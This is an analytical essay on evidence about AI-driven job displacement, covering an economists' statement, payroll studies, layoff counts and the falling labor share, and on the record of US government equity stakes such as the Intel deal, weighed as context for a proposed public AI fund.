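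About 180 people besides the Anthropic and OpenAI staff signed the Statement on the first day, including Acemoglu and Stiglitz, so its authority doesn't depend on the industry. But the industry's signatures don't show that AI companies would accept a stock transfer. The staff gave up nothing by signing a text that names no policy, whereas a stock transfer would take half of their companies' shares.

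### What the signatures show

The signatories disagree about a great deal. Axios mentions Krugman on the left and the historian Niall Ferguson and the economist Tyler Cowen on the right, and says the organizers won such broad agreement by keeping the text "tight and vague". The signatories agreed only that AI might transform the economy, that this could go badly for workers, and that preparation should start now. A few years earlier, many economists would have refused to sign even this much. Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a New York Times article from April, describes their earlier attitude as skepticism "bordering on dismissiveness".

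Acemoglu, of MIT, signed despite having long argued that AI would do little for productivity. He told Guggenheim that the acceleration in late 2025 and early 2026 had surprised him. Noah Smith's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, on Noahpinion, quotes a post in which Acemoglu said he had not felt able to sign the first version and had helped to revise it. He most warmly endorsed the ending, about steering AI to complement humans, which he has advocated for over a decade. His signature therefore reflects a change in the text as well as a change of mind. *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a month later he was arguing that giving in to fear was the worst response to AI.

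His forecast is also milder than some accounts of it. In the summary at the top of the newsletter, Guggenheim writes that Acemoglu thinks "10 percent job displacement within the next decade is likely". In the interview, Acemoglu said AI could "definitely" do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years and that the disruption would be huge. A company may be able to use AI for a job and still keep the worker, because the worker also does other things or because AI costs more. Ten percent of American jobs is about 16 million, so if a quarter of them disappeared, 4 million people would need other work. Acemoglu said Amodei thought AI would do 40% or 50% of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, and called that "unrealistic".

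A list of signatures cannot show how likely displacement is. It also cannot show what economists in general believe, because no one counts those who disagree and don't sign. Buie-Moltz, writing for the University of Virginia's business school, describes the Statement as the view of its individual signatories in an "unsettled debate".

Surveys are better for this purpose because they also count the people who disagree. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Platformer reports that five of them, fewer than a third, expected net losses, while eight expected no net change and three expected net growth. The Journal's question was also much more relevant to a fund than the statement signed by 16 laureates.

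The sample is tiny, though, and the Journal chose its 16 economists because they were prominent. Even if it had picked them at random, five out of 16 would be consistent with anything from about 14% to 56% of the profession expecting net losses.

The survey also contradicts the Statement less than it seems to. "No net change" means only that new jobs would make up for lost ones. If AI eliminated 5 million jobs and created 5 million others, 5 million people would still have lost their jobs, and the new jobs might be in other places or need other skills. An economist could expect this and still sign a warning about large-scale displacement. For a fund meant to compensate people whom AI has harmed, the number of jobs lost matters more than the net change, and the Journal's result doesn't show how many lost jobs the 16 economists expected.

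Platformer found similar views when it asked seven experts for a podcast series. Most of them doubted that AI would cause mass long-term unemployment, though they expected it to change most jobs dramatically. Lichtenberg noted in Fortune's first report that Nela Richardson, the chief economist of the payroll company ADP, has described much of the debate as "guesswork". A survey asking hundreds of economists for the probability that, say, 5% of workers would lose their jobs to AI by 2035 would be far more useful to Congress than the Journal's survey or a list of signatures.

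### Objections to the Statement

The most common complaint is that the Statement is empty, and one of the signatories shares it. Mordecai Kurz, an economist at Stanford, signed it but told Guggenheim that it was "too weak" because it set out no principle for governments to follow. Smith declined to sign, mainly because he feared that if the organizers later published a list of policies, people would associate it with everyone who had signed the Statement. Schena's article shows that this fear was reasonable, because within three weeks, even without a second text, a headline had mentioned the laureates alongside Sanders's plan.

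Brynjolfsson's stated aims partly answer this. He told the New York Times, as Platformer reports, that he wanted economists and policymakers to take AI's disruptive potential more seriously, and that better data was among his highest priorities. A vague statement can achieve the first aim. But it could also have asked plainly for better data, since hardly anyone who signed would have objected.

Smith's other objection is to "steering". He argues that inventors can't know in advance whether a technology will replace workers or help them, and that this is harder to predict when the technology has more general uses. James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of the steam engine. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary, but hiring and pay for radiologists then rose. Smith concludes that a panel of experts trying to favor worker-friendly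 AI would hand out rewards and punishments more or less at random.

John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution made a similar point more bluntly. Axios quotes him as writing that he was glad nobody had decided to steer the steam engine, and he thought the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. In his post on why he signed, Acemoglu argued that AI needs a change of direction because the industry has already chosen one. He called the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work".

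This explains why he wants to steer AI, but it doesn't show that anyone would know how to do it. Kurz comes closer when he says that companies can choose how they design AI. A government could influence that choice without judging individual inventions. If it taxed wages less and equipment more, for example, a company would save less by replacing a worker. Smith's objection is strong against a panel that picks technologies but weaker against broad incentives like this.

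The friendliest critic is Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's longtime co-author. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he agreed that economists must work to understand AI but disliked that the statement's third sentence puts job losses before higher living standards. He also rejected what he calls "upstream governance", or building new rules and institutions before anyone knows what the effects will be. He argued that the harm may turn out to be small, or that existing institutions may be able to handle it. In his own version of the statement, he put the gains first and described the task as building the ability to respond quickly.

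McAfee also changed the opening from "may" to "is likely to". He refused to sign, but he is more confident about AI's progress than signing required, so economists missing from the list don't necessarily doubt the technology.

Korinek's comment in the press release, that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late", is the natural answer to both McAfee and Cochrane. Who is right depends on whether the harm would come faster than governments could react. McAfee has a good case for cash payments, because Congress approved pandemic relief in the spring of 2020 and the Treasury sent out the first payments within weeks. A fund is much harder to improvise, since it needs a law, managers and assets, and then time for returns to build up. If it is meant to be ready for a sudden wave of displacement, it has to be set up before the harm is certain, as Korinek argues.

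But the arguments about steering hardly affect the case for a fund. A fund that held shares across the whole industry would not need to predict which inventions will replace workers. Smith or Cochrane might well dislike public ownership, but they would need a separate argument against it.

### The pace of AI progress

The Statement's first sentence is the easiest to test. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) introduced a measure of progress called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. On METR's tasks, which largely involve software, the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour.

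At that rate an hour becomes eight hours, a full working day, after three doublings, or 21 months. The ten years in the Statement would contain about 17 doublings, enough to multiply the original hour by about 131,000. Nobody can be sure that the trend will last that long, but even eight doublings would turn an hour into 256 hours, more than six working weeks. Acemoglu's remark about the acceleration in late 2025 and early 2026 suggests that progress has sped up since METR published the paper.

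Cunningham works at METR and helped organize the statement, so METR's results are not a wholly independent check on it. But the results come from tests of models, not opinion, and they make the phrase "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" look cautious. McAfee's "is likely to" now seems the better wording.

They are much weaker evidence for the second and third sentences. A model that succeeds half the time is useful to a programmer who can check its work, but less so to a business that needs the right answer nearly every time. Software also suits AI unusually well because a computer can test whether a program works, while much of the work in nursing, sales or management has no such test. Companies also have to buy the systems, reorganize around them and decide whether they need fewer people. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement,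 although the employment gap it attributes to AI had widened to 19% for young workers.

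## Data on jobs

By December 2026, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, economists could check some of these warnings against employment figures. The 19% gap comes from the most detailed of these figures, the ADP payroll records used in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). ADP runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. The paper covers a fixed set of those firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The first version came out in August 2025, and the August 2026 revision adds almost another year of data.

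Brynjolfsson also helped organize the Statement, so the study is not independent of it. But its first finding hardly supports a warning about mass job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so the team reports no widespread displacement. The sample contains only firms that survived the whole period, and they grew faster than employers nationally, so the 6% probably overstates job growth in the country as a whole.

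### The gap for young workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave each occupation an exposure score, an estimate of how much of its work a language model could do. They ranked the occupations by score and split them into five groups. Software development is in the most exposed group, while cleaning and manual labor are in the least exposed.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. If those jobs had kept pace with the others, there would have been 110:

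1 − 89/110 ≈ 19%

Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in other jobs, so the figure does not mean that one in five young workers in exposed jobs was out of work. Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%, though employment in every older age group grew, by as much as 11%. Experienced workers in exposed jobs had no comparable gap.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both exposed and less exposed occupations. Base pay followed much the same trend in both groups, but it excludes bonuses and stock, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

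The gap has grown from 15% in July 2025 to 19%, by the same measure. The headline figures in earlier versions of the study, 13% and then 16%, came from a different method, so comparing the old 13% with the new 19% exaggerates the change.

### Whether AI caused it

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Their best evidence that it played a part comes from Anthropic's data on whether people hand tasks over to its model Claude or work on them with it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly handed tasks over. Employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers, in occupations where users mainly worked with Claude.

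The team also tested other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some other respect. The table shows the difference in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| Other factors taken into account | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
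| All three | −8.0 |

Leaving out technology firms makes little difference to the gap. Interest rates explain almost none of it and remote work explains a little, but controlling for education halves it. With all three factors included, the remaining gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

It isn't clear how to read the result on education. AI may be best at the kind of written, formal knowledge that colleges teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. Or something else may have hurt young graduates, such as the pandemic's disruption of their schooling. Both explanations could easily be partly right.

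Timing is another difficulty. Exposed jobs gained about 13 points on the least exposed early in the pandemic, by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The end of a temporary boom would explain the first 13 points of that fall. It would not explain the other 17, which took exposed jobs below their pre-pandemic level relative to the least exposed, or why the decline continued after interest rates had peaked.

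### What other studies find

Fortune (2026) reported that critics disputed the first version as soon as it appeared. The most serious challenge is now the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which covers the whole population. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the survey, which is within the survey's margin of error.

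The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services: 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. They differ mostly on education, health care and public administration, partly because of changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The gap looks real in white-collar industries, but the data don't support applying the 19% to all young Americans.

Other researchers, whose results Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss, have found both less and more:

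- Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings. They found that the link between AI and fewer junior jobs becomes much weaker once remote work is taken into account. When the Stanford team applied nearly the same method to payroll data, the link held up, so the disagreement probably comes from the data.
- Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau found a similar pattern by age and industry in government records, though some of it may have begun before ChatGPT.
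- Benjamin Hyman and colleagues studied unemployment claims in California and found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. The payroll study found no such rise.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that no single study should count as definitive. That seems right. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, but how much is still very uncertain.

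### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

The news most often reports counts of layoffs, which miss people who were never hired. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported that Goldman Sachs economists had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or discharge well over a million people in an ordinary month.

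The count could be too low because it includes only cuts that a company announced and attributed to AI. It leaves out hiring freezes, jobs that a company never advertises and teams that shrink as people leave. Some employers may also avoid mentioning AI because doing so makes them look heartless.

It could also be too high, because a company that hired too many people or has weak sales may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, doubts that automation alone explains the layoffs, because there is still little evidence that generative AI makes workplaces more productive.

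In April, Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas raised a third possibility, that companies may be cutting jobs to free up money for AI, whether or not AI can do the work. Those workers would have lost their jobs because of spending on AI, without being replaced by it. A fund that compensated only workers whom AI had replaced would exclude them, which would be hard to defend.

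Challenger's firm keeps its own count of job cuts attributed to AI, which varies widely from month to month. Employers cited AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. AI's actual effect on jobs is unlikely to have fallen by 97% in five months. A few large announcements can largely determine a month's figure, and the reasons companies prefer to give for cuts can change.

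Goldman has also used a model to estimate the effect without relying on what companies say. As of June, it estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in industries that AI affects. That is more than twice the monthly average of layoffs that companies attribute to AI, but small compared with total employment.

Goldman's economists also estimate that construction jobs tied to data centers have risen to 319,000 above trend since 2022. Subtracting the 208,000 from this figure does not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the two measure different things. The 208,000 is a running total of people who lost jobs, many of whom have since found others. The 319,000 compares employment in certain building trades with what it would have been if they had grown like the rest of construction. The construction jobs end when the building is finished, and few people laid off from jobs such as graphic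 design can retrain as electricians before then.

### Unemployment, payrolls and the labor share

The national figures for November 2026 show no clear sign of mass displacement. The unemployment rate was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). But employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, whereas forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its job figures for September and October by a combined 78,000.

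Low unemployment and weak hiring can go together when fewer people want work. Rainey (2026) noted in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labor force, which is everyone who has a job or is looking for one, shrank by about a million in a year. Over the same period, the number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million. The number of people in work therefore barely changed in the household survey that produces these figures, and the unemployment rate fell because people left the labor force. The separate survey of employers showed stronger growth, with an average gain of 67,000 jobs a month over the previous year.

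Economists disagreed about what the report meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought the country was close to full employment and had few people left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the report "shockingly weak" and said there was little hiring or firing. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) cited high interest rates and inflation. Retirement and lower immigration can also shrink a labor force. With so many other causes, an AI effect of 11,000 jobs a month, or even several times that, could go unnoticed in the monthly totals.

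The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is a better measure of who gains from growth. In the third quarter of 2026, employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income as wages and benefits, according to Commerce Department figures in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the first year since 1929 that workers received less than half. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reported that corporate profits reached a record share.

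The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports that a second official measure, which covers businesses outside farming, also reached a record low. The 52.8% and 49.6% figures measure different things, so the difference between them does not mean that labor's share fell three points in one quarter.

Most of the decline in labor's share of national income predates generative AI, though AI may be adding to it now. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech that the share stayed between 60% and 65% for decades after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows it mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. Phillips attributes some of the recent fall to workers'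 weaker bargaining position. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, said that the productivity gains so far also predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, 2026).

### Why better AI need not show up at once

AI agents improved greatly over the same period. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, a test that gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

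A sixteenfold improvement need not show up in the employment figures immediately. The payroll study ends in June 2026, five months before Anthropic published that score, and November's jobs report came too early for many companies to have reorganized around the new model. Only 25% of US workplaces used AI at all by late 2026, according to the Census Bureau survey that Goldman cites.

An agent that falls short on 59% of projects still needs someone to check its work. And if AI makes a service much cheaper, customers may buy more of it, so the company may need as many people as before.

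The index most directly measures the work of freelancers, who are not on anyone's payroll. If clients gave this work to AI instead, the loss would not appear in the ADP data, the monthly payroll count or any company's layoff announcement.

Employers may also delay AI layoffs until a recession. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reported in October that Goldman's Joseph Briggs had found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, the data could show few job losses from AI for years and then many within months. A public AI fund would then face its largest claims when its stock was worth least, because share prices usually fall in a recession.

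### Goldman's projection of 15 million

In June 2026 Goldman raised its estimate of the share of US jobs that generative AI could displace to more than 9%, or about 15 million workers, over a transition of about ten years. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) replaced "could" with "will" in its headline. Any such estimate depends on assumptions about which tasks AI will be able to do, how many companies will adopt it, and how often they will cut jobs instead of producing more. Modest changes in these assumptions can move the total by millions.

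Spread evenly over ten years, 15 million is 125,000 people a month, about 25 times the average rate of layoffs attributed to AI so far. The pace would have to increase greatly for the projection to come true. AI's growing abilities make that possible, but the job data do not yet show it.

The effect of AI job losses on unemployment depends at least as much on their speed as on their total, because the people affected would not all be out of work at the same time. If 15 million people lost their jobs at a rate of 1.5 million a year, and each took six months to find another, about 750,000 would be unemployed because of AI at any moment. That would add roughly 0.4 percentage points to an unemployment rate of 4.0%. If all 15 million lost their jobs within two years, the increase would be about 2.2 points, and probably more, because finding work takes longer when many others are looking.

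### The loss a fund would have to meet

The size of the loss depends on which of these readings is right. The rough annual amounts in the table are based on the assumptions that people who lose a job find another at 10% less than average pay (about $68,000 a year at November's average hourly earnings and hours), and that young people who are not hired miss out on positions worth $45,000 a year.

| Reading | People affected | Annual loss |
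|---|---|---|
| Layoffs that companies attribute to AI | 208,000 | $1.4 billion |
| Missing jobs for people aged 22 to 25 | 180,000 to 1.1 million | $8 billion to $50 billion |
| Goldman's projection, once complete | 15 million | $100 billion |
| A one-point fall in the labor share | All workers | $330 billion |

The upper figure for young people comes from applying the ADP gap to about 9 million full-time workers of that age. The lower figure is a sixth of that, based on the ratio between the Census survey and the payroll data. Both figures assume that AI caused the whole gap, and neither subtracts what these people earn in other jobs. The amount for the labor share is based on an economy of about $33 trillion, the size implied by Goldman's figures on AI investment.

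People who have been laid off are the easiest to compensate because each has a former employer and a former wage. Their losses can last. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reported that workers aged 35 and over were hit hardest and that finding a new job took about five weeks longer. But compensating laid-off workers would cost $1.4 billion a year, which Congress could pay out of the ordinary budget without needing half the stock of the AI industry.

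Young people who were never hired are much harder to help, because they have no lost wage to replace and nobody can tell which applicants would have got a job without AI. Unemployment insurance and wage insurance depend on a previous job, so neither would reach someone looking for a first one. A fund could pay for training or subsidize employers who hire beginners, or it could pay everyone in the age group, including the many who lost nothing.

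Goldman's projection best supports a large fund for displaced workers, because the losses would be big and would fall on identifiable people. It is also the one reading that had not come true by December 2026. The fund would therefore be insurance, and Congress would have to decide what to do with its income if the losses never came.

If the main loss is the falling labor share, there is no separate group of victims to identify, and an equal payment to everyone makes more sense. But this is a weaker argument for owning AI stock in particular. The labor share had been falling for two decades before ChatGPT, as profits rose across the economy, so a fund meant to give the public part of those profits should own shares in many industries.

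## The record of government stakes

A US fund that owned shares in many industries could start with some that the government already has. Schena puts these holdings at 30 deals worth $27 billion (the exact total was $26.7 billion). The figures come from *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (the CFR tracker), a public list that senior fellow Jonathan Hillman maintains at the Council on Foreign Relations.

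### What the $27 billion measures

Hillman compiles the tracker from open sources. For each deal he records the terms, the agencies and legal authorities involved, any private or foreign partners, and the milestones to watch. He includes "quasi-equity" as well as ordinary shares. *The Shareholder State*, a Council on Foreign Relations essay on the same deals, describes quasi-equity as warrants, options and hybrid instruments whose risks and returns resemble those of shares. The tracker can therefore include deals in which the government never acquires shares.

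Hillman calls the $26.7 billion the value of investments the government has "announced". Roytburg (2026) wrote in Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* that the administration "has invested" that sum, which suggests that the money has already been paid. Hillman's wording is safer, because an agency can announce a deal well before it signs a binding contract or pays anything. Some of the total may also be loans, since half of the first 16 deals involved debt, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests*.

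The total also doesn't show what the stakes are worth today. In July 2026 the Intel stake alone was worth $42 billion, more than one and a half times the announced value of all 30 deals.

The figures were already slightly out of date when Fortune republished Schena's article on July 31. *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026) had raised the count to 37 deals a day earlier, and by early November its latest version had reached 48 deals and $30.3 billion. The DFC in the table is the Development Finance Corporation, the federal government's development bank.

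| Version | Announced value | Deals | Commerce | Defense | DFC | Energy | Sum of agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July 2026 | $26.7 billion | 30 | 17 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 32 |
| July 30, 2026 | $27.6 billion | 37 | 24 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 39 |
| Early November 2026 | $30.3 billion | 48 | 29 | 13 | 6 | 2 | 50 |

In every version, the agency counts add up to two more than the number of deals, almost certainly because deals shared by two agencies are counted twice. The Departments of Defense and Commerce, for example, both took part in an agreement with the South Korean metals company Korea Zinc, so it would count once for each. Two shared deals would produce the same excess in every version, while an addition error would probably not have stayed at exactly two through two updates.

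Between mid-July and November the number of deals rose by 60% but their value by only 13%, so the newer deals are much smaller. The seven that Hillman added by July 30 averaged about $130 million each. They all came from Commerce and are probably the seven companies that Stoll's *Trump Admin Eyes Government Stakes In 7 More Companies* described as having signed letters of intent, which leave the final terms to later negotiations.

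The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts companies instead of deals in its *Government Ownership Dashboard*. It includes pending agreements and leaves out the DFC, because Congress expressly gave that agency the power to buy minority stakes. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) cited Cato's figure of 40 companies in November. Taking the six DFC deals out of Hillman's 48 leaves 42, which is close to Cato's figure despite the different methods.

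### Intel

The Intel deal makes up a third of the $26.7 billion. On August 22, 2025, Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each:

433.3 million × $20.47 ≈ $8.9 billion

The government paid for its stake with money it had already promised Intel. About $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip manufacturing. The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a program to supply the Pentagon with secure chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the reasoning on television that week: "We should get an equity stake for our money."

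Trump said the United States had paid nothing for the shares, which he valued at about $11 billion. That is true in the sense that the government already owed Intel the grants, provided Intel met its commitments. But the government gave up some of its power to enforce those commitments. The deal removed two conditions on the $2.2 billion in CHIPS Act grants that Intel had already received. One let the government take money back, which the CHIPS program allowed when a company missed its deadlines. The other gave the government a share of the profits if a project did much better than expected.

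This was a poor exchange for anyone who wants the government to receive regular income. Profit-sharing could have produced cash, while Intel's shares currently pay no dividend because the company suspended it in 2024. The shares do have far more potential to gain in value.

The government also has little say over how Intel operates. It has no board seat or special right to information, and it has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It has a five-year warrant to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but can use it only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. The warrant seems intended to discourage Intel from selling the foundry, since a sale would let the government buy shares cheaply at the other shareholders' expense.

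Roytburg reported that about two-thirds of the 433.3 million shares went to the Commerce Department when the deal closed. The rest are in escrow, held by a third party until Intel meets milestones under the Pentagon program. This split matches the funding, since $3.2 billion at $20.47 a share would buy about 156 million shares, or 36% of the total.

Intel must hand over the escrowed shares at a fixed price, so its liability grows when the market price rises. In its report for the quarter ending June 27, 2026, Intel valued this liability at $15.6 billion and recorded a $12.5 billion paper loss on it for that period. Without that loss, Intel would have made about $1.7 billion before tax instead of losing $10.8 billion.

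The value of the government's stake has swung widely. The table shows the value of all 433.3 million shares, including those in escrow, using figures from Roytburg and from Phillips's *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (2026).

| Date | Price per share | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (deal price) | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
| June 22, 2026 (record close) | $140.94 | $61 billion |
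| Late July 2026 | about $97 | $42 billion |
| November 6, 2026 | $56.28 | $24 billion |

In early July Trump said the government had made "60 or $70 billion" on Intel. Even at Intel's record share price, the gain was about $52 billion. By November 6 the gain had fallen to $15.5 billion, though the stake was still worth 2.75 times what the government paid. If none of the escrowed shares had been released by then, the shares the government actually held were worth about $15.6 billion.

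The steepest drop came on October 30, when the shares fell 29%. Intel had just given a weak forecast, which *Intel shares plummet more than 20% following weak guidance* (Wheatley, 2026) linked to a slowdown in the PC market. But Phillips notes that Intel's data center revenue had risen 78% in the latest quarter, and that shares of two other chip companies, Arm and Marvell, had also fallen by more than half from their June records. Investors had paid very high prices for companies connected with AI and then changed their minds about many of them at once. A fund that owned only AI stock would face the same risk, even if it held dozens of companies.

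Phillips argues that Washington can hold its shares through such a swing because it paid with grants and "has no bills to meet". But a fund that supported people who had lost their jobs would have bills. If it had owned only the Intel stake and spent 4% of its value each year, its annual budget would have been about $2.4 billion at the June price and less than $1 billion at the November price.

How the government obtained the stake is now the subject of a lawsuit. Earlier in August 2025, Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents first reported by WIRED, including Intel's notes of a call with Commerce Department lawyer David Shapiro. According to the notes, Shapiro warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted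 that the board could refuse but said he could not predict the consequences. The directors stated in their minutes that the proposed terms were not attractive and approved the deal two days later.

Intel shareholder Richard Paisner calls this extortion. He sued Intel's directors and the Commerce Department in Delaware's federal court on April 10, 2026 (Justia, *Paisner v. Tan et al*, 2026). Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The court has scheduled a hearing for December 10, 2026. If Paisner's account is right, the deal's large paper profit is weak evidence of how well the government would do as an ordinary investor, because ordinary investors can't pressure a company into selling them cheap shares.

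### How the other deals differ

Most of the other deals look different from Intel's. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred shares in MP Materials, which operates the only rare-earth mine in the United States. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, puts the stake at 15% and says it made the department the company's largest shareholder. The department also received warrants, made a separate loan, guaranteed a minimum price and promised to buy all the magnets from a new plant for ten years.

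The Defense Department is therefore an owner, a lender and a customer of MP Materials, which makes the stake hard to judge as an investment. Suppose the department pays $100 million more for magnets than they would cost elsewhere. The company's profit rises by up to $100 million, and its shares may rise too, but the department's 15% stake entitles it to at most $15 million of that profit. The department could report a gain on its shares while the taxpayer lost money overall. The deal might still be worthwhile, since its purpose is to have a source of magnets that China can't cut off.

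Schena's other example of a government stake is U.S. Steel. The government received a golden share in June 2025, when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company. The share gives the government a veto over major business decisions but, as Cato notes, "no conventional economic interest", so it is not a useful model for a fund meant to share profits.

Nine of the 30 deals in the mid-July total are with quantum computing companies. Commerce announced all nine in a single week, and moeonmargin's *The US Government Is Now a Shareholder in 26 Companies* dates the official press release to May 21, 2026. Roytburg describes these deals as closer to term sheets, which set out the main points of an agreement before lawyers write a binding contract. If so, nearly a third of the deals Schena counted were not yet firm when he wrote.

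Stakes in private companies are even harder to follow. Publicly traded companies must file reports with the SEC, which is how outsiders know about Intel's escrow arrangement. Vulcan Elements, which makes magnets, and xLight, which is developing a light source for chipmaking machines, do not file such reports. The Fulcrum's *Trump’s State Capitalism Marks a Radical Break in U.S. Policy*, an opinion column from mid-2026, counted stakes in 14 private and 14 publicly traded companies. For about half of the companies, then, the public depends on what the agency or company chooses to announce.

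Several other deals rely on rights to buy shares later:

- The Defense Department has a ten-year option to buy another 3.75% of Trilogy Metals at one cent a share. Part of the option depends on the construction of a road to the company's mines in Alaska.
- The Energy Department restructured a loan to Lithium Americas and received warrants for 5% of the company, also at one cent a share, plus a 5% economic stake in its joint venture with General Motors.
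- The government can force Westinghouse, which builds nuclear reactors, to sell shares to the public if the company's value passes $30 billion. It also has an option on 20% of the firm.
- In the Korea Zinc deal, the Defense Department owns 40% of a joint venture, which in turn was to receive roughly 10% of the parent company. Its indirect share of Korea Zinc would be about 4%.

A warrant to buy a share for one cent is almost the same as a free share, while the Westinghouse option pays off only if the company becomes much more valuable. Adding them into a single dollar total hides this difference. Anyone who wanted to put all the stakes into one fund would first have to value each one, and the private companies have no market price to start from.

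### Whether the deals form a strategy

CSIS calls the holdings a "strategic portfolio", and the deals do share the goal of making the United States less dependent on China for goods its industry and military need. According to CSIS, the country imports 72% of its rare earths from China, which also does more than 90% of the world's refining. After China restricted rare earth exports in April and October 2025, the US government invested more in minerals companies, which accounted for nine of the first 16 deals.

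The administration's case for the Intel stake was similar. Fortune (2025) reported before the deal that the aim was technological independence, since Intel was the only major company making advanced chips at scale in the United States. Reducing dependence on China is a clear aim that explains most of the choices of industry, but not why the government chose one company over its rivals, or shares over a loan.

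*The Shareholder State* gives a reasonable explanation of why the government would buy shares instead of offering loans or grants. A young mining company may be unable to repay a loan, and a grant would give the benefit of public money to its existing shareholders. Buying shares gives the company money it doesn't have to repay and gives taxpayers part of any gain. A government stake can also attract private investors. Partners such as J.P. Morgan, Goldman Sachs and an Emirati state fund had put another $4.75 billion into the early deals, though some of them might have invested anyway. CSIS cites the $450 billion of private investment in US chipmaking since 2022 as an example of this effect, but for most of that time the government was giving the companies grants and owned no shares in them.

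There is much less sign of a common plan for managing the stakes. At least four agencies made the deals, and Roytburg found no consolidated government list of what they own. A host of the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* called the holdings "all over the place". The fullest public record is Hillman's tracker, which comes from a think tank.

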